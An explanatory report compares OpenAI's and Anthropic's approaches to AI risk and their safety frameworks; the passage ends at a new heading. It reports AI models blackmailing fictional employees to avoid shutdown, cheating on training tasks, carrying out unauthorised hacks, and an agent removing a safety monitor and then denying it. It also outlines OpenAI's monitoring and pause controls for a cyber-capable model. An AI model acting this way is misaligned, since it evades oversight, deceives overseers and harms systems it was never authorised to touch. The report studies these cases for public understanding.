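# OpenAI, Anthropic and the stricter safety camp: how they differ on AI risk

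## The two companies and the terms of the dispute

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes its rival Claude, are AI companies based in San Francisco. Their heads, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei respectively, both say that advanced AI could do catastrophic damage, and both companies keep building it. They disagree about which harms society should accept in exchange for the benefits, who should get the strongest models, what the law should require and how fast to go. They have moved closer on speed. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, said within days of one another that AI development needs to slow down, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Outside the two companies, some researchers and campaigners think nobody should build such systems until someone can show that they are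 safe, while some other developers think OpenAI and Anthropic both want too many rules.

### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so the models that qualify change over time. GPT-2 qualified in 2019 because it could write a coherent page of prose, although it occasionally made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In 2026 the term refers to systems like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

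*Misuse* is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write ten thousand personal letters, each posing as the victim's bank. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against the wishes of its developers or users in ways they cannot stop or correct. For example, an AI agent told to keep a company's servers running might copy itself to outside machines before an update, leaving the engineers unable to find every copy.

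Those two terms describe the cause of a harm, and another two describe its size. A *bounded risk* has a limited worst outcome that people understand well enough to weigh against the benefits. For example, a model that writes better spam wastes people's time and costs some of them money, but nobody expects it to destroy a country. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable irreversible damage, such as a model that guides a small group through making and releasing a contagious pathogen.

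The size of a danger doesn't depend on its cause. Spam and the pathogen are both misuse, though one is far more serious than the other. An agent that escapes its owner's control might delete a database that the owner can restore from a backup, or it might do damage that can't be undone. Knowing that a danger is "only misuse" therefore helps little in judging how serious it is, and much of the dispute between the two companies is about which dangers are as minor as spam and which are as severe as the pathogen.

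### GPT-2 and the first withheld model

Before Anthropic existed, people now on both sides of the dispute first decided together whether to withhold a model. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it wrote reasonable text about half the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive information). It therefore released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

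OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to talk. It said it was not sure the decision was right, and many researchers thought it was wrong. The online magazine The Gradient published both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* lamented the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source", the practice of publishing software for anyone to use and change, while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that weighing the risk of misuse before release was the only sustainable way for AI research to progress.

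In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal to release the full model with a schedule, which it called *staged release*. It would publish the models from smallest to largest and study how people used each one before releasing the next. The version released in February was 8% of the size of the full one, according to MIT Technology Review. In May OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters to everyone and gave the two largest to selected partners in AI and security research. Before each step it considered how easily people could produce convincing text with a model of that size, how soon others would build their own, and what evidence there was of real use. For a while others copied this caution. According to a timeline that OpenAI published after six months, the AI company Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the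 Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of a similar system, GROVER.

OpenAI released the full model that November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". A survey by partners at Cornell University suggested that the last increase in size made little difference. People gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. But partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, testing this with four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's text, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone. By then, other groups had published larger models.

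Critics can take the nine quiet months as proof that the fuss was needless, while defenders can credit the careful release. The evidence doesn't settle who is right, because nobody knows what would have happened if the full model had come out in February, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The same argument returned in 2026, over much stronger models and actual computer break-ins.

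The names on the February announcement include Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one of them remembers the GPT-2 launch as a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" that they did together before doing a much larger one.

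### Why Anthropic's founders left

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies for an account that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried in March 2026. They found that the dispute over safety was entangled with one over power and credit.

The difference in outlook was visible as early as 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI. In a group house in San Francisco, he and Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and now its president, argued about who should hear how fast AI was moving. Brockman wanted to tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei thought it was better to tell the government first on sensitive questions. Brockman later came to see the exchange as an example of a core difference between the two companies, and it sounds much like their 2026 argument over who should have the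 strongest models.

In 2017 OpenAI needed money, and its leaders discussed raising it from governments. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. According to their account, Amodei thought this tantamount to treason and considered quitting. Kevin Roose of The Atlantic, who interviewed more than 150 people, describes a planned auction among governments for the rights to the future technology. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of Roose's reporting by 龙, quotes a December 2017 email in which Amodei told colleagues that the plan would worsen an arms race. OpenAI disputes this history. Its spokesperson told Roose that the company briefly considered becoming an international project but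 "never" considered selling AGI to any country. Five people with knowledge of the plan described it to Roose as a sale.

OpenAI's charter, its public statement of principles, promised that the company would stop competing with a safer AGI project, if one appeared, and help it instead. While OpenAI negotiated a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei pressed for terms that would give Microsoft no veto over a merger with such a project, and Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. A press report saved in *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak's dated notes on the company, attributes the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after that investment, citing two people familiar with the matter.

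Other grievances had little to do with AI risk. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project, felt that Altman underplayed his contribution, and was angry to be left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. In early 2020 Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of getting colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and said that another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis started shouting.

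By the end of 2020, Amodei would stay at OpenAI only if he reported directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman. In his last weeks there, he wrote a memo that divided AI companies into "market" companies, which hope to improve the world by selling products, and "public good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He put OpenAI in the market group, while his ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. Nearly a dozen employees left with the Amodeis, and in May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million.

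The founders have since described the decision as a duty. "None of us wanted to found a company," one says in *Building Anthropic*. Another recalls not wanting to leave, doubting that more AI labs would be good for the world, and arguing for a long time that the group should set up a safety research nonprofit. The need for capital counted against that idea. Amodei now prefers not to dwell on the split. Business Today (2026) quoted him in June as "completely at peace" with the two companies going their own ways, and as content to let the market and public opinion judge.

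Most of this testimony comes from people with a stake in the dispute, speaking years later. Anthropic also benefits from the account in which its founders left OpenAI on principle; Hagey and Jin report that its brand strategy presents it as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. But the 2017 email and the 2020 memo date from before Anthropic had anything to sell, so the safety motive is hard to dismiss as marketing. Amodei's safety concerns were also closely tied to his personal distrust, because he thought the technology was dangerous and did not trust the people in charge of it.

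### The companies today

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions, access to its models and advertising in ChatGPT. In June 2026 it was seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of around $1 trillion, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, but in September it postponed the listing until at least 2027.

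Anthropic, which sells Claude, is a public benefit corporation too, and its shares have traded publicly since November. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), trustees with no financial interest in the company choose a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and pointed out that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trustees.

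### Two meanings of "stricter safety"

People often call Anthropic the stricter company on safety, meaning stricter than OpenAI. Campaigners who want a halt judge both companies against what they believe the danger requires, and consider both lax. The two opinions are compatible. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with a "relatively strong" safety culture but says it is still inadequate.

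In this report, "stricter safety camp" refers only to the researchers and campaigners who want frontier AI development stopped, or capped until someone shows it to be safe. The term does not include Anthropic.

### Events of 2026

- **February:** Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts mock advertising in chatbots; Altman calls them "clearly dishonest", Fortune (2026) reports.
- **By early March:** Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out over the use of AI in war, and OpenAI agrees to do classified work, the background to Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*.
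- **March:** Anthropic is suing the Trump administration, which has barred it from Pentagon business.
- **June:** Anthropic files confidentially for a stock-market listing on the 1st; OpenAI follows a week later.
- **By early September:** The "Hugging Face incident" raises questions about OpenAI's security, which Brockman debates with Thompson (2026), in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.
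- **3 September:** OpenAI announces GPT-6 Astra.
- **September:** An Anthropic researcher resigns with a warning about AI's threat to humanity.
- **September:** Amodei publishes an essay on pacing, which means slowing frontier development without stopping it.
- **September:** Anthropic commits itself to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's; Altman says OpenAI will follow.
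- **October:** Altman gives an interview in favour of accepting bounded harms in return for wide access.
- **October:** Commentators debate a leaked Anthropic draft of an AI bill.
- **26 October:** Anthropic files its public prospectus.
- **19 November:** Anthropic's shares start trading, as the Associated Press reports in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

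## OpenAI's case: accept bounded harms and give people wide access

In October 2026, Politico asked Sam Altman how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differs from Anthropic's. He answered that society should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency, meaning their power to choose and act for themselves. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*, a report for Fortune, Altman would refuse a deal that guaranteed no major hacks, no scams and no other misuse if it required tight restrictions on access. He expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. He said society should accept "bounded risks" that people understand but refuse "the really catastrophic risk". That includes a serious loss of control to AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should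 accept some harm from AI"*.

Altman backed Anthropic's call for slower development on the day Amodei published it. Three weeks later, in October, he objected to keeping people away from AI. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026), published by Fox Business, overstates the gap between him and Anthropic by presenting his October remarks as pushback against that call.

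All the "bad things" he listed are things people do with AI. But in the summer before the interview, OpenAI's own models carried out more than one unauthorised hack. Such hacks are closer to the loss of control he ruled out than to the scams he would accept.

### The argument, step by step

Altman gave his view in conversation and left some steps unspoken. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

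1. People who have access to AI will do far more good with it than harm.
2. Nobody can give millions of people a useful general tool and prevent every bad use of it. A model that helps a shop write to its customers can also help a fraudster write to them.
3. Getting misuse close to zero would therefore take severe restrictions on who may use AI.
4. Such restrictions are dangerous in themselves, because they leave the benefits, and the power that comes with them, to the few who still have access.
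5. Many of the harms that come with wide access are bounded. People understand scams and ordinary hacks, and can limit and repair the damage.
6. Society should therefore accept those harms in exchange for the benefits and the freedom.
7. Catastrophic risks are a different matter, and society should not accept them for any benefit.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. Without it, a cautious person could accept that AI is enormously useful and still prefer to wait, since a cure would still be valuable if it arrived five years late. Altman denies that waiting is the safe choice. He told Politico that shutting people out "also is a way that this can go horribly wrong", because they lose the control over the future that they should have. Delay could also do permanent damage, because a small group that had the strongest AI to itself for several years might gain a lead in wealth and power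 that nobody could later reverse.

The third step is weaker, because many policies lie between giving everyone the strongest models and giving them to almost nobody. Altman contrasted his view with the idea that, because of the danger, a single lab should keep AI to itself and distribute the benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". But few proposed rules go that far. Stanciuc reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models. Such rules would not affect the shop or its letters.

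The first step is a forecast, and Altman gave no figures for it. Even if he is right about the number of good uses, a single bad use could outweigh many of them, so the argument also depends on its last step.

### Liberty and safety

Altman had explained the fourth step at more length in August, on David Senra's podcast. He described two fears, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). One is that AI escapes human control, and the other is that a handful of companies or people end up controlling AI and nobody else has a say. He thinks fear of the first can bring about the second. He said some people are "so nervous about the magnitude of those risks" that they feel a need to protect the world and conclude that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

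SiliconANGLE took this as a veiled reference to Amodei. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* goes further and attributes to Altman the view that governments should not regulate AI. His quoted words don't support that, and in the same month OpenAI backed a California law that requires AI companies to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. He was objecting to concentrated control, which governments can cause or prevent.

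He instead wants "society and the model" to "evolve together", with people's choices steering the technology. OpenAI had put the same idea more formally in March. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "democratized access" the best path forward and rejects AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few".

Access here mostly means using models that OpenAI runs. OpenAI has released two *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, change and run without the company's involvement, but it keeps its strongest models on its own computers. This lets it watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. It also leaves OpenAI among the few companies whose power Altman worries about, and access to ChatGPT doesn't give people a say in how OpenAI trains it.

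### Learning by release

To give people access without being reckless, OpenAI uses *iterative deployment*. It releases successively stronger models so that developers and society learn from real use. The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early version, and OpenAI still lists iterative deployment among the goals behind its rules for model behaviour.

Wide release is supposed to teach the developer what people do with a model, which testers inside the company can only guess at. ChatGPT shows how poor those guesses can be. Altman has recalled that outside developers had access to the underlying model for about ten months before OpenAI built the chatbot, and that he had expected one of them to build something like it first. Bad uses are just as hard to predict. Once a model is released, fraudsters try to exploit it, and the developer can find and fix the safeguards that fail. Meanwhile,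 schools, banks and lawmakers learn what the technology can do by dealing with it.

Releasing early should do less harm than releasing late because the early models are weaker. Suppose a company builds four models, each better at deception than the last. If it releases them one at a time, a bank first sees clumsy scam letters, then good ones, then cloned voices, and can improve its checks after each. If the company releases only the fourth, the bank faces it with no practice. Mistakes are also easier to correct while few people depend on a product. All this assumes that each model is only slightly more capable than the last and that the bank can adapt before the next one arrives.

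Altman made parts of this case in 2023. He worried that AI's growing skill at writing code could be used for cyberattacks, and that other developers would not adopt OpenAI's safety limits. He said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023) that society had "a limited amount of time to figure out how to react". He also signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. That June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Says 'There Are Many Ways' AI Could Go Wrong* (2023), he argued that the benefits outweighed the downsides and that global regulation would be "a better answer than stopping it".

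His basic argument has hardly changed since. He holds that the technology is dangerous but its benefits are larger, so society should manage the danger instead of giving up the technology. In 2023 he warned about careless developers and authoritarian governments, and by 2026 he was also warning about people who would restrict AI for safety's sake. He is no less concerned about the models themselves, and in September he told Axios (2026) that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody".

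On Senra's podcast, Altman admitted that he had expected far more disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. But companies needed time to change their software, budgets, compliance processes and staff responsibilities. Altman welcomes the delay, which he thinks will make the transition "smoother and slower". It supports the case for iterative deployment, because it leaves a gap between a model's release and its full effect on the economy, but it helps less against misuse. Criminals don't have to wait for compliance approval, so the harms of a new model may well arrive before most of the benefits.

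### The Preparedness Framework

Step seven of the argument requires OpenAI to recognise a catastrophic risk before accepting it. To do this, OpenAI uses a safety framework, a set of published rules that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. It set out these rules in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and wrote in May 2026 that the framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The process has four stages.

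OpenAI first decides which capabilities to track. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* lists five criteria: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. The three categories that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts dangers it understands less well into a second group for research. This group includes nuclear and radiological threats, models that copy themselves and adapt, models that undermine safeguards, and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Persuasion is in neither group. OpenAI handles it through other rules, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning.

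OpenAI then compares each model with two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier or increase their scale, and *Critical* if it could create new ones. In biology, roughly, a High model would help a person with basic training make a known threat, while a Critical model would help an expert create a new threat.

**Safeguarding.** OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, sets out what reaching High requires in each category:

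| Category | Safeguards at the High threshold |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; protection against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | The same, and probably protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The Decoder reports that the group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

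The 2025 framework is less strict than it first appears. It did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needs, and OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* drew attention to this second clause. The clause makes some sense because withholding a capability achieves little once anybody can get it elsewhere. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

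The missing details about Critical models became urgent on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI isolated the computers on which Astra trained and ran, so that one compromised program could not by itself reach the internet. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small piece of text). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which check the model's use of tools for data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

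OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, a substantial amount for a company that is short of it. OpenAI also promised to revise the framework. Less than four weeks after the finding, it announced GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI wants models like Astra to be available "responsibly and broadly", though releasing a model with such skills may seem to contradict the argument's last step. Its reason is that defenders should use strong hacking models to find weaknesses before attackers do. So even near the Critical threshold, the company treats wide access as a source of safety, provided the safeguards hold.

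### What the Model Spec tells models to do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs whether the company may release a model. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, covers how a released model handles each request. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

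These values often conflict, most obviously when the most useful answer is also harmful. The model should then apply OpenAI's firm limits first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that models must never help with "critical and high severity harms", such as acts of violence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these limits unchanged in the new version. For an earlier version, OpenAI gave the example of detailed instructions for building a bomb, which the model should refuse to give anyone. In the same passage, the company encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, on the principle that no idea is off limits for discussion.

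Within the firm limits, the model settles conflicts between instructions by following a *chain of command*. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. The model should still consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

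If the model thinks the user is making a mistake, it should say so and then leave the decision to the user. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender may later regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. OpenAI's reason is that a model which privately decides what people "really" want replaces their judgment with its own. This applies Altman's view of society to a single conversation, and it works well for the email, where the sender bears much of the harm. It works less well when the harm falls on someone outside the conversation, such as the victim of a scam, which is why the Spec also needs the firm limits.

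Mowshowitz considers the new document solid, much like its predecessor. His main complaint is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, though the change may make little practical difference. He welcomes a new section that requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, which is directly relevant to the loss of control that Altman excludes.

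The Spec is a statement of aims, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Constantin points out that the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Failures that nobody can undo

Learning by release depends on being able to correct mistakes afterwards. If a model turns out to be good at writing spam, its developer can tighten the safeguards and email providers can improve their filters. But if a model helps a small group release a contagious pathogen, the disease will keep spreading even if the developer withdraws the model within minutes. Harmless releases of models too weak to help make a pathogen are almost no evidence that it will be safe to release the first model that can.

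OpenAI answers that it does not intend to learn about such dangers by releasing models. The framework gives special attention to harms that are hard to reverse, and OpenAI tests models for the relevant capabilities before releasing them. For Critical models, the safeguards start during training. OpenAI has also shown that it will pause even when doing so sets it back. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. A defender of iterative deployment can add that developers can learn from weaker models what stronger ones will do, while the failures are still small.

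This is a good answer if OpenAI spots the dangerous capability before it does any damage. Its record is mixed. In biology, OpenAI saw in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold and announced extra safeguards and testing in advance. In cybersecurity, it found some gaps only after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Until then it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it acknowledges that this monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools. Most of the repairs it then made were to the environments where it trains and tests models, where a danger can appear before there is any release to learn from. OpenAI was able to pause, rebuild its defences and carry on because the failure that exposed the gaps was recoverable.

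## Anthropic's case: build at the frontier, but more carefully and more slowly

Altman's argument is mostly about what people will do with AI, while Dario Amodei puts more weight on how companies build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If a terrorist asks a model for help with a weapon, the result depends on which safeguards the developer installed and how hard it tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero.

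A careful company can't achieve this alone, because building a safe model doesn't stop a careless rival from releasing a dangerous one. Anthropic's founders therefore needed a reason to think their company would change how other AI companies behave.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls that reason the *Race to the Top*. It begins when Anthropic adopts a burdensome practice, such as publishing a long account of a new model's dangers, and shows that a company can do this and still sell its products. The practice can then spread in several ways. Rivals can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Researchers who care about the practice prefer to work at Anthropic, so a rival that wants to hire them has a reason to adopt it too. Published analyses of risk also help the public judge every AI company, including those that publish none.

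Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. When they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates do, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same thing happen with customers and the press.

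Some public evidence also supports the theory. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out. Some companies also copied Anthropic's bioweapons filters, and California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The timing fits, but governments were already asking companies for such policies in late 2023, so Anthropic wasn't the only influence.

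Amodei doesn't use the name to mean that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A company can do the most to raise its rivals' standards when it is ahead of them, but to stay ahead it must keep building stronger models, which speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, but has also at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Overall, he says, its record vindicates the strategy.

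Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards good practice and the other towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that this is worthwhile only if the practices at "the top" are good enough to make superintelligence safe, and he thinks they are "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei concedes in his essay that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could drop back to second place, keep some of its influence and do less to speed up the field. Amodei answers only that the effect is weaker from behind. The case for staying in the lead depends on how much weaker it is, and Amodei gives no estimate.

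Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about the recruiting example. People who want a job at Anthropic may praise the practice because they have to fit in there, and the company they reject then overestimates how much recruits care about it. He still thinks the effects are usually good, and a misunderstanding can still lead a rival to improve its safeguards.

### The dangers Amodei expects

Amodei described what this care is meant to prevent in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He asks readers to imagine advising a government on national security when a new country appears with 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions in the time anyone else takes one. He calls AI at this level "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it might arrive within one or two years, though it could take considerably longer.

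The adviser has five things to worry about. First, the country might have hostile aims of its own, which is the risk of losing control of AI. Second, even if it simply obeys, terrorists might use some of its geniuses. Third, a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Fourth, even if it only trades peacefully, it could put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth among very few people. Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Fifth, a century of progress in a decade might cause other problems, such as people becoming addicted to AI companions or losing their sense of purpose.

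Amodei worries more about biological attacks than about any other way terrorists might use AI. At present, people who could make a plague seldom want to. A molecular biologist with a doctorate usually has a good career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers doesn't have the skill. An AI that walked the loner through every step would remove this accidental protection. Amodei accepts that many loners might lack the patience for a months-long project, but he doesn't want to rely on that. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

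Anthropic responded with *classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block output related to bioweapons. For some models, they account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. A competitor could save that money by leaving them out. The Race to the Top doesn't guarantee that it won't, so Amodei wants laws as well as companies that set a good example.

He ranks the groups that might seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and then AI companies. He admits that naming AI companies is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one.

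### Why he rejects both doom and a halt

Amodei uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of talking about AI risk. The argument he has in mind is that power helps with nearly all of the many goals developers train a model to achieve, from designing drugs to writing apps, so the model learns to seek power in general and, once it is capable enough, takes it from people. Amodei objects that people mistake this vague argument about incentives for proof. In his experience, clean theories about how models will behave are often wrong. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and he sees little sign that they pursue one narrow goal at any cost.

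That answer is only partial, since a system with a hundred goals may have as much use for power as a system with one. But Amodei accepts a more modest version of the worry. Training is unpredictable, so models will develop some strange behaviours. Some will be persistent, some will be destructive, and in a very capable model a few could be both. He cites Anthropic's own experiments, in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but left it able to. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, on the grounds that this would help them understand the tasks. The need for such a counterintuitive fix makes it hard to be confident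 about how the next model will behave.

In January Amodei wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, and that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so almost as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He left room only for "a slight moderation" in pace. Democracies could deny those states advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

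By November his position had shifted. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. But he now wants developers to "slow down enough" to get through the most dangerous period, and the rest of his essay proposes legislation to require this. He explains the shift by saying that everything is happening faster, with AI overtaking people in one field after another.

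The January argument limits the November one. If China won't stop, a slowdown in the democracies has to end before China catches up. So unless China agrees to slow down too, how much caution Amodei can offer depends on how far ahead the democracies are.

### How the Responsible Scaling Policy works

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, covers only catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, names four dangerous capabilities. For each, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what the company thinks every frontier developer should be able to show.

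| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its current classifiers, access controls and security, or better ones | Individuals and small teams don't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | The same, even for well-funded teams |
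| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | The AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
| Do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Keep and analyse records of all critical AI development; test models' behaviour; pursue unusually strong security | Nobody, including top states and the company's own chief executive, can use the model to cause a catastrophe, and it is unlikely to cause one by itself |

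Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to everyone on known weapons and sabotage. It doesn't promise this for automated research, and says it can't guarantee by itself that such advanced AI would be safe.

That last threshold is also the hardest to define. For now, Anthropic applies it only to AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also counts if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and further acceleration seems likely. In July Anthropic added that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

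Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* on what its models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe and how well the safeguards work. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk that remains. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Sometimes they may argue that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on this argument, the report must also be approved by the board and by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the board.

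A report requires outside review only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information, though the trustees can request a review at other times. Anthropic also publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of nonbinding safety goals, and publicly grades itself against them.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

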